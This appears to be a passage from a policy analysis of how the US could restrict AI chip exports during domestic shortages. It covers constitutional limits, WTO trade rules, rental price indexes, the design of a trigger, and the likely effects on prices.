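In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The ruling apparently left the power to impose embargoes intact, according to an analysis in Lawfare. A President could therefore probably use IEEPA to stop chip exports during an emergency, but not to tax them.

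The Defense Production Act, which FEMA used for masks in 2020, is closer in purpose to a shortage control. It lets the President put defence orders ahead of others and allocate scarce materials. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, however, the President must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption and hardship in that market. The military's need for chips might satisfy this test, but long waits at cloud companies would not, unless the government treated their work as part of national defence.

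Administrations have interpreted that term broadly. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains of "an ever-expanding definition of national defense". In October 2026 the government announced up to $150 million for oil refineries under another part of the act, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). The act would be harder to apply to chips than to masks, which customs officers could hold at the border in 2020. A server travelling from Taiwan to Norway never crosses the US border, so the government would have to give orders to Nvidia itself.

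### The ban on export taxes

The Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The southern states wanted this clause in 1787 because they feared that a northern majority in Congress would tax their crops. The clause now rules out the most common kind of price trigger, so Congress could not enact a tax formula like Russia's for chips leaving the United States.

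The Supreme Court has applied the Export Clause broadly, striking down taxes on shipping documents for exports and on the insurance of exported goods. The government may charge exporters for a service, but the charge has to match their use of it. A charge based on the value of the goods is unlikely to qualify, and a tax that rises with the price of chips would be based on their value.

Congress may tax all chips alike, whether they are sold at home or exported. But such a tax would not favour domestic buyers, and refunding it to them would make it resemble an export tax.

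ECRA also bans fees "in connection with" licence applications. This reversed the policy of the 1979 act, which expressly mentioned licence fees as a way to put pressure on countries that restricted their own supplies. An auction of export licences, which officials considered in 1973, would now conflict with the fee ban and perhaps with the Constitution. Quotas and licences don't raise the constitutional problem if the government gives them out for free.

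Dong notes that some cases suggest the Export Clause covers only goods shipped from American soil, and that the Supreme Court has not settled the point. Congress might therefore be able to impose a sliding charge on chips shipped directly from Taiwan to a foreign buyer, if it also changed the fee ban. No court has tested such a charge.

### The 25 percent charge on the H200

The Trump administration tried two ways of collecting money from chip exports. One, announced in August 2025, was to have Nvidia pay 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. Nvidia's general counsel, Timothy Teter, testified under oath on 2 December 2026 that the company never paid. *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* (Gooding, 2026) quotes him as telling Congress that there was "no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing" to support the payment. He cited both the fee ban and the Constitution.

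For the H200, the government used an import tariff instead. The January rule requires chips bound for China to pass through the United States for testing, and a presidential proclamation puts a 25 percent tariff on them when they enter the country. The tariff on a $30,000 chip would be $7,500. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, startups, research, public agencies and several other domestic uses, so the tariff may apply only to chips that will be re-exported.

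The proclamation relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the President "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes three disputes about it.

- **Section 232.** Opponents argue that the tariff isn't meant to adjust imports, because the government itself requires the chips to enter the country and then taxes them for doing so. Supporters reply that the Supreme Court has accepted duties and licence fees under Section 232, that courts have usually given presidents some leeway, and that Nvidia could avoid the tariff by making the chips in the United States.
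- **The fee ban.** Opponents say the tariff is a fee "in connection with" an export licence, because the government announced the payment and the licences as one deal. Supporters say that a tariff collected by customs under another law has no formal link to a licence. No court appears to have interpreted the ban.
- **The Export Clause.** Opponents say the tariff burdens goods because they are going to be exported. Supporters say it is a tax on imports, and that it might also apply to some chips that stay in the country.

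The opponents seem to have the stronger constitutional argument. The Supreme Court looks at how a tax works in practice, and this one applies to chips that would otherwise never have come to America. The suggestion that Nvidia could make them there is theoretical for now. Fritz (2026) points out in *How the Trump Administration Found a Constitutional Workaround* that no American factory can make the H200 or the MI325X. But the supporters have a reasonable argument from the text of Section 232, which, unlike IEEPA, authorises duties.

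If the tariff survived, a President might try to vary it with the domestic price of chips, which would create a price trigger without an official export tax. This would make the constitutional problem worse, because the tariff would be even harder to explain as a response to imports. The tariff would also not cover chips shipped directly from Taiwan to foreign buyers.

The courts may never decide, because Nvidia could lose its licences if it won a case against the tariff and so has little reason to bring one. Dong argues that others could sue, including American customers whose orders are late or more expensive because of Chinese demand. They would have to show that the payment led the government to grant the licences and that the licences delayed their chips. In January 2026 two Nvidia shareholders went to court in Delaware, but they asked only for company records. The dispute has since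 moved to Congress, where the Democrat Gregory Meeks accused Trump and Nvidia of breaching the constitutional limits (Shilov, 2026, *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*).

### The trade rules prefer taxes

Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods among members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), bans restrictions on exports, including quotas and licences, but exempts "duties, taxes or other charges". Because the American Constitution bans taxes on exports, the United States has to restrict them with the instruments that the treaty generally forbids.

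A licensing system can breach Article XI even if officials approve most applications. In 1988 a GATT panel ruled that Japan's delays of up to three months in licensing semiconductor exports were themselves an illegal restriction. Japan had introduced the controls under an agreement with the United States to stop Japanese companies from selling chips too cheaply. The panel also objected to informal government pressure on exporters. The January 2026 rule, which makes companies promise to hold back exports, would very likely count as a restriction too. It is less clear how the treaty treats an American ban on a shipment from one foreign country to another.

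The United States would then need an exception. Article XI itself permits restrictions "temporarily applied to prevent or relieve critical shortages" of food or other products essential to the exporting country. The WTO's Appellate Body interpreted these words in 2012, in a case about China's restrictions on raw materials. China failed to justify its export quota on a grade of bauxite used to line steel furnaces. In 2022, a panel also rejected Indonesia's argument that the exception covered its ban on nickel ore exports because its own industry needed the ore. In both cases, the exporting country had to prove that it met the conditions.

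**Is the restriction temporary?** The Appellate Body said that a restriction must last for a limited time and bridge a passing need. China's bauxite quota had lasted at least a decade and seemed likely to continue until the bauxite ran out. A chip control that ended automatically when delivery times recovered would be much easier to defend. The January rule has no end date, though its supply condition stops mattering when there are enough chips. If the shortage dates from 2022, as Gregory Allen's account suggests, it would also be harder to describe as passing. Setting the control to expire after six months or a year would help, provided the government did not keep renewing it.

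**Are the chips essential?** The Appellate Body defined essential products as absolutely indispensable or necessary. They need not be food, and the panel in the Chinese case accepted bauxite as essential because the steel industry depended on it. AI chips could reasonably qualify on the same basis, since much of American industry and government now uses them. The argument is weaker for some other chips the January rule protects, such as gaming cards.

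The American case would probably fail on whether the shortage is critical. A critical shortage is one that is of decisive importance or has reached a turning point, so a long queue is not enough. Waits for new orders are long, but Nvidia still expected to grow fast, and existing orders were mostly arriving on schedule. American data centres were still expanding, though more slowly than their owners wanted. The case would be much stronger if a war or earthquake stopped production in Taiwan. High prices alone would not be enough, because the exception refers to shortages and does not mention price.

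**Would the restriction prevent or relieve a shortage?** Blocking AI chip sales to China would relieve little, since Nvidia has stopped selling them there. A control on all foreign buyers would free more chips, but it would hurt American allies.

A restriction that passed all four tests would also have to satisfy Article XIII, which requires a country that restricts exports to one WTO member to restrict them similarly to all others. The January rule and the GAIN AI Act both single out China or a small group of countries. Treating every foreign buyer alike would satisfy Article XIII but defeat the policy of selling freely to friendly countries.

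### The exceptions for short supply

Article XX contains a more lenient exception for products in "general or local short supply". In a 2016 case about solar panels in India, the Appellate Body said that a product is in short supply when all sources, domestic and foreign, can't meet demand in the relevant market, so a lack of domestic factories is not enough. AI chips would probably qualify, because American buyers can't make up a shortage with imports.

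But Article XX requires the measure to respect every member's right to "an equitable share of the international supply" and to end when the shortage does. A promise to fill every American order before any Chinese one is hard to reconcile with an equitable share. The 50 percent cap would be easier to defend, because it at least leaves China a fixed proportion. Article XX also forbids arbitrary discrimination between countries in the same situation.

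Another clause of Article XX comes closer to a price trigger. It lets a government restrict exports of a raw material to supply its own processing industry while a stabilisation plan keeps the domestic price below the world price. The United States has no such plan for chips. The clause also forbids using the restriction to protect that industry or increase its exports, which would be a problem for a policy meant to keep American AI companies ahead.

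### The security exception

Article XXI allows a country to take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain situations, including war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each country judges this for itself, but WTO panels disagree. In a 2019 case about Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit, the panel decided it could check whether an emergency existed and whether the measure was a plausible response to it. Using a similar approach, panels ruled in 2022 against American tariffs on steel and aluminium, because they did not think a worldwide glut of steel was such an emergency.

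A ban on selling the fastest chips to China has a fair chance of passing this test if a panel accepts that relations between the two countries are bad enough. A supply condition weakens the defence, because if the United States will sell China the chips as soon as American customers have theirs, it is harder to argue that it must withhold them for security. The government could reply that relative computing power matters, so sales become safer once American needs are met. That reply supports the cap better than it supports the promise not to delay orders. Restrictions on sales to Norway or Canada would be very hard to defend as a security measure.

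Facts that support one defence therefore weaken the other. The United States would have a stronger shortage defence if the control covered every country and ended with the shortage, but a stronger security defence if it covered only rivals and lasted as long as the threat.

### What a ruling would be worth

In December 2022, China requested formal consultations at the WTO over American chip controls. The United States replied that the WTO was not the place to settle national security matters. If China took the case to a panel and won, the United States could appeal to the Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments. The panel's report would not be binding while the appeal was pending. Indonesia made such an appeal in the nickel case, and the United States did so over steel.

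The EU, China and many other WTO members have agreed on a substitute appeals procedure, but the United States has not joined, so China would not be able to get the WTO's permission to retaliate. It could retaliate anyway, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, which many electronics and weapons makers need. A 2021 EU law allows the bloc to impose countermeasures when an opponent blocks a case with an appeal that nobody can hear.

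American officials might also regret arguing that the shortage exception covers AI chips. The United States was one of the countries that brought the raw materials case against China, in which it argued that the exception was narrow. China could invoke a broader exception the next time it cut off minerals that American factories need.

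## What should count as a shortage, and how would it be measured?

Rental prices give the earliest sign of a chip shortage, but the published indexes differ too much for any one of them to trigger export restrictions by itself. In early December 2026, Nvidia's B200 chip rented for $8.92 an hour according to one index and $6.62 according to another. Officials could use an index to decide when to open an inquiry, then check whether American buyers were waiting for chips before restricting exports.

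A shortage exists when buyers who would pay the going price can't get the good. If sellers raise prices far enough, the queue disappears and the scarcity shows only in the price. Both happen with AI chips. Nvidia's customers wait for months, so Nvidia must be charging less than some of them would pay. Companies that rent out chips change their prices more readily, so scarcity raises rental prices. Officials might therefore reach different answers depending on whether they looked at queues or prices.

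### Five possible measures

| Measure | Who holds the data | Delay | Who could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | Nvidia, server makers and resellers | Days for asking prices, months for contract prices | Sellers, through private discounts |
| Rental index | Index publishers, using cloud companies' prices | Hours to a month | Cloud companies, through the rates they post |
| Waiting time | Chip and server makers | None for quotes, months for actual deliveries | Sellers, by quoting Americans short waits |
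| Backlog | Sellers | Up to a quarter | Buyers, by ordering more than they need |
| Share sold at home | Sellers | Up to a quarter | Sellers, by invoicing American subsidiaries for chips used abroad |

Purchase prices are hard to find. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* introduced a series of median asking prices for eight-chip servers, which put a new H100 (the H200's predecessor) at $40,555 and a B300 at $68,035. But large buyers negotiate their prices in private. The consultancy IntuitionLabs found estimates of $3 million to $6.5 million for the same rack of 72 Nvidia chips, depending on the method. A seller may also keep its price unchanged during a shortage and make customers wait, as American copper producers did in the 1960s.

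Waiting time is the measure closest to what a supply rule is meant to protect, but it depends on the buyer. According to *Why Blackwell Didn't Ease the H100 Market*, a lender's article, Nvidia had committed its output of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, to the largest cloud companies through mid-2026. Those companies had chips on the way, while a hospital placing its first order would have joined the back of the queue. A rule would therefore need to specify a standard case, such as the median wait that several server makers quote to a new customer. Even then, nobody can check a 30-week quote given in June until the following January, and a seller that wants to export has a reason to quote too short a wait.

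The backlog has the opposite weakness, because buyers can inflate it. A company that fears a shortage may order from three suppliers and later cancel two of the orders. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that, according to brokers, some startups seemed to have rented more than they could use. The GAIN AI Act would have let a single overdue request count as a backlog. Officials could instead count only orders with a large non-refundable deposit. This would not be unusual, since renters in this market typically pay 25 percent in advance for terms of three months or more.

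The share of output sold at home is a poor measure of shortage because it can fall while domestic supply grows. If a company makes 100,000 chips and sells 80 percent of them at home, Americans get 80,000. If output doubles and the share falls to 60 percent, they get 120,000. A rule can still use a share to limit exports, as the January rule does with its 50 percent cap.

A shortage could also be measured by the price of AI itself. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, showed that chip rents rose during 2026 while the price of tokens, the fragments of text AI companies bill for, fell. He attributed the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. A law firm using a commercial chatbot was therefore paying less, while a university renting chips to train its own models was paying more. A shortage rule has to specify which of them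 it protects. The sponsors of the GAIN AI Act had universities and startups in mind, which suggests using the price of chips.

### How far rents rose in 2026

Most rental indexes give the cost of renting one chip for one hour. The research firm SemiAnalysis publishes several. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a composite of prices from "hyperscalers", large cloud companies such as Amazon, and "neoclouds", smaller firms that specialise in renting AI chips. The composite uses at most one price an hour from each provider and gives hyperscalers more weight. For the H100, it also includes surveys of contract prices.

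Ornn, another index publisher, uses only completed rentals, according to *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts* (Chowdhry, 2026). Silicon Data's main indexes cover what neoclouds charge for on-demand rentals, which require no long commitment (CME Group, *The new currency for the AI economy*).

S&P Global joined them on 1 December with its Platts assessments. *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026) lists 16 daily prices for renting four Nvidia chips, either on demand or on terms that let the provider interrupt the service. The prices are given both per hour and per million tokens of output.

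InternetUA's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives two early December figures for the B200: $8.92 from Ornn and $6.62 from SemiAnalysis. The investor Tomasz Tunguz recorded Ornn's spring prices for the B200 and the B200's premium over the H200, from which the H200's price can be calculated.

| Chip | Index | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
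| H100, one-year contract | SemiAnalysis | $1.78 in January | $2.40 in April | +35% |
| H100, composite | SemiAnalysis | $2.82 in January | $2.80 in March | −1% |
| H200 | Ornn | $2.03 in early March | $3.15 in late April | +55% |
| B200 | Ornn | $2.31 in early March | $8.92 in early December | +286% |
| B200 | SemiAnalysis | $3.68 in April | $6.62 in early December | +80% |

The contract prices are midpoints of SemiAnalysis's published 25th-to-75th-percentile range. Older chips also became more expensive. Silicon Data's founder said in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that prices had risen 15 to 20 percent since January for the H100, the B200 and even the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020. There is no starting price for the B300, but EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put its rental price at $10.85 on 28 November, on an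 index it did not name.

Ornn's B200 price almost quadrupled, but it started very low. In March it was below SemiAnalysis's composite for the much slower H100. From late April to early December, Ornn's and SemiAnalysis's indexes both rose 80 percent, but most of the rise came before September on SemiAnalysis's index and after it on Ornn's.

In the spring, the indexes had even moved in opposite directions. GPU Markets' *Decomposing the B200 curve* (2026), from a small new publisher, found that advertised B200 rents fell from $6.66 to $5.88 between mid-March and mid-April. Ornn's price roughly doubled over about the same weeks.

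### Why the indexes disagree

Some indexes record the rates providers advertise, and others record the rates customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October, renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour on an index of completed rentals and $3.53 on a sample of 36 advertised rates. The lower figure gives more weight to large rentals, and large customers usually get discounts. EconoTimes named neither publisher, but the first index as described resembles Ornn's, since both use only completed rentals.

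An index's price also depends on which companies it covers. In October, Amazon's on-demand rate was equivalent to $6.88 an hour per H100, while the neocloud Lambda listed $3.99, according to IntuitionLabs. An index that leaves out hyperscalers therefore misses the most expensive part of the market. Yet SemiAnalysis, which gives hyperscalers extra weight, reports a lower B200 price than Ornn, possibly because Ornn's index tracks the last few chips available at short notice, whose price can be much higher than what most customers pay.

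Contract length explains two figures in the table that seem to conflict. SemiAnalysis marked on-demand H100s as sold out from February 2026, and one-year contracts became much more expensive, but its composite hardly moved. A provider can leave its posted rate unchanged after renting out its last chip. This may not be the whole explanation, because SemiAnalysis tries to pick sources whose prices do move. Still, an official watching only the composite would have missed the shortage.

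Prices for different chips can also move in opposite directions. On the index that EconoTimes quoted, the H200's price rose 14.7 percent in the last full week of November while the B300's fell 5.7 percent. A trigger based on the newest chip would have shown conditions easing while an older chip, which many smaller buyers use, became scarcer.

Suppose a law had restricted exports whenever renting a B200 cost more than $7.50 an hour. In early December the restriction would have applied on Ornn's index, where the price was $8.92, but not on SemiAnalysis's, where it was $6.62. A rule based on the rate of increase could have had the same problem. Over the previous three months the price had risen 40 percent on Ornn's index, from $6.38, and 19.9 percent on SemiAnalysis's, from $5.52, so a 20 percent threshold would have been crossed only on Ornn's.

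### Who could move an index

The American cloud companies that post rents also buy chips, so some of them would benefit from a restriction on exports. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, is already worried about manipulation because exchanges want to sell futures contracts tied to rental indexes, and the law requires that such contracts not be easy to manipulate. Willkie (2026) points out that several of the questions on which the CFTC sought comment concern indexes built partly from rates that the providers set themselves. Comments were due by 20 October, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2026).

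CF Benchmarks' draft method, *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), can be used to estimate how far one company could move an index. The draft uses advertised on-demand prices from fifteen providers and excludes hyperscalers. It caps each provider's weight at 25 percent and drops any provider whose average price is more than 60 percent from the median. A provider at the cap could therefore raise its prices by just under 60 percent, in two or more steps, and lift the index by about 15 percent if everyone else's prices stayed at the median. That would not cross a 20 percent threshold unless rents were already rising a little.

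The same protections can hide a real shock. The draft also excludes a provider whose average price jumps by more than 33 percent from one reading to the next. If an earthquake in Taiwan made all fifteen providers raise rents by 40 percent within an hour, the index would exclude them all and republish the old price. SemiAnalysis also rejects sudden jumps it considers implausible. These rules are sensible for catching errors, but they make an index less reliable in the kind of emergency that most easily justifies export restrictions.

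An index of completed rentals is harder to influence, because someone has to pay the reported price. Two related companies could still rent chips to each other at an inflated rate. Futures would add another motive for manipulation, since a trader who had bet on rising or falling rents could profit by pushing the index across the government's threshold. CME Group plans futures on Silicon Data's indexes, and Intercontinental Exchange plans them on Ornn's. The government could reduce the risk of manipulation by requiring two of three named indexes to cross the threshold.

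### Designing a trigger

The design here starts with a percentage rise in price, which works for chips of any age. A fixed dollar level goes out of date quickly. SemiAnalysis's composite H100 rental price fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.82 in January 2026 as newer chips arrived. A $5 threshold set in 2023 would have restricted exports until early 2024 and never again, even after on-demand H100s sold out.

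Rents can jump in a week and fall back, so the design compares the average of the latest three months with that of the previous three. A longer period would filter out more noise but delay the response.

**Starting and ending.** An inquiry opens if the average has risen by at least 20 percent. Any restriction ends when the three-month average falls to within 10 percent of its level before the rise. The test for ending a restriction has to use the level of rents rather than their rate of increase, because the rate would soon fall to zero if rents rose steeply and then stayed high.

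The head of BIS has 14 days to decide whether chips are the cause and whether a restriction would help, and must publish the reasons either way. A restriction lapses after six months unless BIS repeats the whole finding.

The table applies this design to SemiAnalysis's monthly prices for one-year H100 contracts, again using midpoints.

| Month | Price | Three-month average | Change from previous three months | Result |
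|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $1.73 | $1.72 | −3.7% | None |
| January 2026 | $1.78 | $1.74 | +0.5% | None |
| February 2026 | $2.08 | $1.86 | +7.7% | None |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | $2.07 | +20.4% | Inquiry opens |
| April 2026 | $2.40 | $2.28 | +30.6% | Still above ending level |

The inquiry would open at the start of April, when the March figure was complete, and a restriction could begin by mid-April. By then, rents had been rising sharply since February. The October to December average was $1.72, so the restriction would end once the three-month average fell to about $1.89. Otherwise it would lapse in mid-October.

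The result is sensitive to the choice of price measure. With the top of SemiAnalysis's price range instead of the midpoint, the March increase is 19.3 percent and the inquiry opens a month later. With the composite, no inquiry opens, because the average was $2.82 both from October to December and from January to March. One publisher's data for a single chip therefore show either a 20 percent rise or none, depending on the type of rental.

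The ending rule is also flawed because older chips normally become cheaper. The H100's price might eventually fall below $1.89 because customers had moved to newer models that were still scarce. BIS could guard against this by tracking the price of whichever chip had the largest American sales over the past year, but it would need a new baseline each time that chip changed.

### Rushing before the threshold

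If buyers and sellers know the threshold, they will act before the index reaches it. Stephen Salant analysed a similar problem in *The Vulnerability of Price Stabilization Schemes to Speculative Attack* (1983). In his model, a government holds down the price of a commodity by selling from a stock it owns. Speculators know the price will rise when the stock runs out, so they want to own the commodity just before then. If they all expect the price to jump on a certain day, each of them can gain by buying a day earlier, and the same reasoning applies to the day before. They therefore buy all the remaining stock at once, as soon as it is small enough that the price afterwards won't be below what they paid. The scheme collapses while the government still has enough stock to meet ordinary demand for some time.

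A chip trigger creates a similar deadline, although it involves no government stock. Suppose American customers receive 30,000 B200s a month and foreign customers 10,000. Exports will stop for six months if the rent passes $7.50, and it has reached $7.30. Foreign customers offer extra money to get their next two months' deliveries early. If the seller agrees, it ships 30,000 chips abroad this month and only 10,000 at home. American supply falls by two thirds, the rent passes $7.50, and the ban begins. The ban should have kept 60,000 chips at home, but the seller has already shipped 20,000 of them abroad.

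Chip sellers can do this only to a limited extent, because they hold small stocks and would have to break contracts with large American customers. Where exports need a licence, sellers would have to get it in advance, so they might apply for more licences than they needed and keep them unused. Still, advance warning has set off rushes in other goods, such as American scrap metal in 1973.

American buyers have reason to wait if they expect the ban to make chips cheaper, but to order early and order more than they need if they fear a long queue or if the trigger depends on backlog. Their motive to hoard is stronger near the end of a restriction. As rents fall toward the level that would end it, buyers expect exports to resume and chips to become scarcer, so they sign long contracts while they can. This pushes rents up again and prolongs the restriction.

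Replacing the ban with a quota would remove much of the reward for rushing. In the example, the government could allow exports of 5,000 chips a month for six months, or 30,000 in total, and subtract whatever exporters had shipped above the normal level in the preceding three months. The exporters, who had already rushed out 20,000 extra chips, could then export only 10,000 more. Officials could also tighten export limits in several small steps, so that exporters would gain little by rushing to beat any one threshold. Keeping the threshold secret would make it harder to act in advance, but companies would then have to guess when their exports might stop.

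### Scarce power, memory and credit

High rental prices for chips show that working chips are scarce, but the cause may be a lack of finished data centres, electricity or financing. Keeping more chips in the country relieves the shortage only if chips themselves are lacking.

Data centres often lack power. TrendForce's *Global Hi-Tech Industry Research Report* noted in June 2026 that grid and equipment limits were delaying data centres in North America. SemiAnalysis reported that one site, involving STACK Infrastructure and Oracle, had slipped to 2029 because it had no gas pipeline and faced burdensome regulation. The firm also stressed that many other projects were on time. 451 Research, cited by 吳, estimates that the world will need more than 60 gigawatts of additional data centre capacity by the end of 2030 to run the servers that manufacturers are expected to ship.

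If chips are sitting unused in American warehouses for lack of electricity, another chip kept at home will sit there too. High chip rents caused by a lack of power should not count as a chip shortage. An order from a company that has nowhere to plug the chips in should not count either, even though it lengthens the backlog. BIS could count an order only if the buyer showed that the site would have power by the delivery date.

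A memory shortage should usually count, since chips for export and chips for American buyers draw on the same supply. It shouldn't count when the exported chip uses a type of memory that the chips ordered by American buyers don't use.

Scarce credit is harder to recognise. SemiAnalysis describes lenders who still prefer projects guaranteed by a hyperscaler or another customer with a strong credit rating. Smaller neoclouds that can't borrow will install fewer chips, and rents will rise even if anyone with cash can buy chips. An export restriction would not help these companies and might make borrowing harder, since lenders would expect to recover less from repossessed chips they couldn't sell abroad.

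Comparing rents with waiting times separates these causes fairly well. When rents are high, long waits suggest too few chips, and short waits suggest a lack of power or credit. In late 2026, rents were far above their spring levels and quoted waits for new B300 orders were 26 weeks or more. That suggests a shortage of chips and their memory, although The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus that autumn.

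### Automatic rules and official judgement

An automatic trigger takes effect quickly, and a company can estimate from published prices when it will apply. It also leaves less room for lobbying by Nvidia, the large cloud companies and foreign governments, which would all have reasons to press an official who had discretion. BIS's hurried approval of H200 licences suggests that political pressure can cut short a review of supply.

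A price index can't show whether the shortage is of chips or of electricity. If a restriction started by mistake, foreign customers would lose deliveries and might not trust American suppliers again, while American buyers would gain nothing. Two reputable indexes can also differ by more than $2 an hour for the same chip, so a person should have to examine the cause before a restriction starts.

An official might never use the power. Australia's resources ministers went more than eight years without using theirs to restrict gas exports. The duty to publish reasons would help, because an official who refused to act during an obvious shortage would have to defend that decision publicly. Congress could also let buyers petition for an inquiry, as it once did for companies that processed scrap metal.

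An automatic rule is better suited to ending the restriction. American cloud companies that had gained priority would want to keep it, and India and the EU both found reasons to extend temporary controls. If the restriction ends when the average reaches the ending level, or after six months without a new finding, those who want it to continue have to make their case again.

Even so, the rule would depend on private publishers. SemiAnalysis says it may refine its inputs and parameters, and CF Benchmarks' draft allows the company to discontinue its index after consulting users. A law that specified an index would therefore also need to specify a substitute and whether BIS must recalculate its baseline when a publisher changes its method.

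## Would keeping chips at home lower prices for domestic buyers?

Keeping AI chips at home would lower American prices, but only slightly if the restriction covered China alone. Cutting off friendly countries too would have a much larger effect, as long as their customers couldn't rent the same chips remotely. Some rental prices fell around the time of the November 2026 rule on remote access, but they had started falling before the rule, and larger new supplies were coming onto the market.

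### The basic model

Over a few months, chipmakers can't increase output much, whatever the price. An export restriction therefore moves chips from foreign buyers to American ones without changing the total. The US price falls until American buyers take the extra chips, and foreign buyers bid up the price of the chips that can still be exported.

How far the price falls depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which buyers change their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. Suppose keeping chips at home raises the domestic supply by 5 percent. With an elasticity of −1, the price falls by about 5 percent. With an elasticity of −0.5, buyers respond half as strongly, so the price has to fall by about 9 percent before they buy all the chips. At −2, it falls by 2.4 percent.

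Nobody has a reliable estimate of the price elasticity of demand for AI chips. Output and rents both rose in 2026 because demand was growing, so market figures don't show how buyers respond to price alone.

The foreign price usually moves more than the home price because the foreign market is smaller. Suppose Americans buy 700 of every 1,000 chips, foreigners buy 300, and everyone pays $30,000. The government then cuts exports by a quarter, to 225. If the elasticity of demand is −1 in both markets, shifting those 75 chips to American buyers lowers the American price to about $27,100 and raises the foreign price to $40,000.

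### China or every foreign buyer

Nvidia's licensed sales to China were roughly 80,000 chips in the quarter ending in October 2026, assuming a price of $30,000 each. JPMorgan expected the whole industry to ship 16.3 million AI chips in 2026, according to a report by The Information that Parekh (2026) quotes in *AI*. China's licensed purchases were about 2 percent of an average quarter's shipments. If exporters had shipped all 879,000 approved chips within the year, the share would have been about 5 percent. Both percentages overstate China's share of computing power, because the H200 is slower than most new chips.

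Chips also reach China despite the controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) uses trade statistics to estimate their value at $11 billion or more in 2026. At about $400,000 for an eight-chip server, $11 billion would buy 220,000 chips, or a little over 1 percent of the industry's output. The estimate is uncertain because the customs category also includes ordinary servers.

The share going to all foreign buyers is harder to estimate, because a company's sales figures may record where it sends the bill rather than where the chips are used. The table is based on the assumptions that this share is 30 percent and that friendly countries can bid for the chips China can no longer buy, and so pay the same price as the United States.

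| Buyers cut off | Share of world output | Price fall at elasticity −0.5 | At −1 | At −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, at the recent rate of licensed sales | 2% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| China, if all approved chips had shipped | 5% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| All foreign buyers | 30% (assumed) | 51% | 30% | 16% |

Nvidia has since stopped its licensed sales to China, so a new restriction on those sales would free no chips for American buyers. Restricting sales to friendly countries could free many. That version of the policy is the most likely to help American buyers, but it also does the most harm to allies.

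The last row of the table also requires foreign customers to stop renting chips in the United States. A Canadian laboratory that can't import B300s but can rent them in Ohio still competes with American renters for the same machines. If every foreign customer did the same, the data centres would be in the United States instead of abroad, but demand and the number of chips wouldn't change, so rents wouldn't either. Some customers couldn't switch, for example because the law requires them to keep data in their own country, so rents might still fall a little.

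American crude oil had a similar problem before 2015, because refiners could buy it cheaply and sell the fuel they made from it at world prices. The November rule limits remote access for Chinese companies, but Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

### Queues, memory and power

Keeping chips at home might not lower Nvidia's own prices at all. If Nvidia continued to charge less than some customers would pay, the extra chips would shorten the wait for domestic buyers, and only the price of renting chips would fall, once the extra ones were running.

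A cancelled export doesn't always become a chip that American buyers want. If Nvidia cancelled an H200 order before production, it could use the memory for B300s. But an H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and a B300 has 288, so the memory for 80,000 H200s would be enough for at most 39,000 B300s. Memory makers would also have to supply it in the taller stacks that the B300 needs, and limited packaging or foundry capacity could reduce the number further.

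Electricity may be scarcer than chips. In October 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, said that "maybe the bottleneck is power", and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that her company had been short of space or power, not chips (both quoted in Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence*, 2025). If they were right, their companies had little immediate use for priority over Chinese buyers. Microsoft still backed the GAIN AI Act, and Amazon reportedly did too, perhaps because they expected chips to become the bottleneck later, as Jassy suggested they might. By late 2026, long waits for new B300 orders suggested that chips were scarce as well.

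### Large buyers and small ones

Startups and universities might get little of the extra supply. For most of 2026, large AI laboratories and cloud companies took almost all new capacity on contracts of up to five years, according to SemiAnalysis data in 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). These buyers could borrow more easily than smaller companies. Hardly anyone traded contracts shorter than three years, whose prices were badly distorted.

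Small buyers paid much more for short contracts. In *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared what data centre companies earn each year from a megawatt of computing. CoreWeave, a large neocloud, earned about $40 million on contracts of three to six months. Five-year contracts brought in $9.7 million to $18.7 million, or about a quarter to just under half as much. These contracts cover different chips and services, which may explain part of the gap.

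The small size of the short-term market could also help small buyers. Suppose only a tenth of all chips are on short contracts. If a restriction adds 1 percent to the total supply and all of it goes to this market, short-term supply grows by 10 percent. With an elasticity of −1, short-term rents fall by about 9 percent. If a large laboratory instead signs a five-year contract for the same chips, small buyers gain only if the laboratory gives up other chips that they can rent.

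A government that wanted to help universities could reserve some of the retained chips for them or require sellers to offer some on short contracts, but the GAIN AI Act did neither.

### The effect on investment

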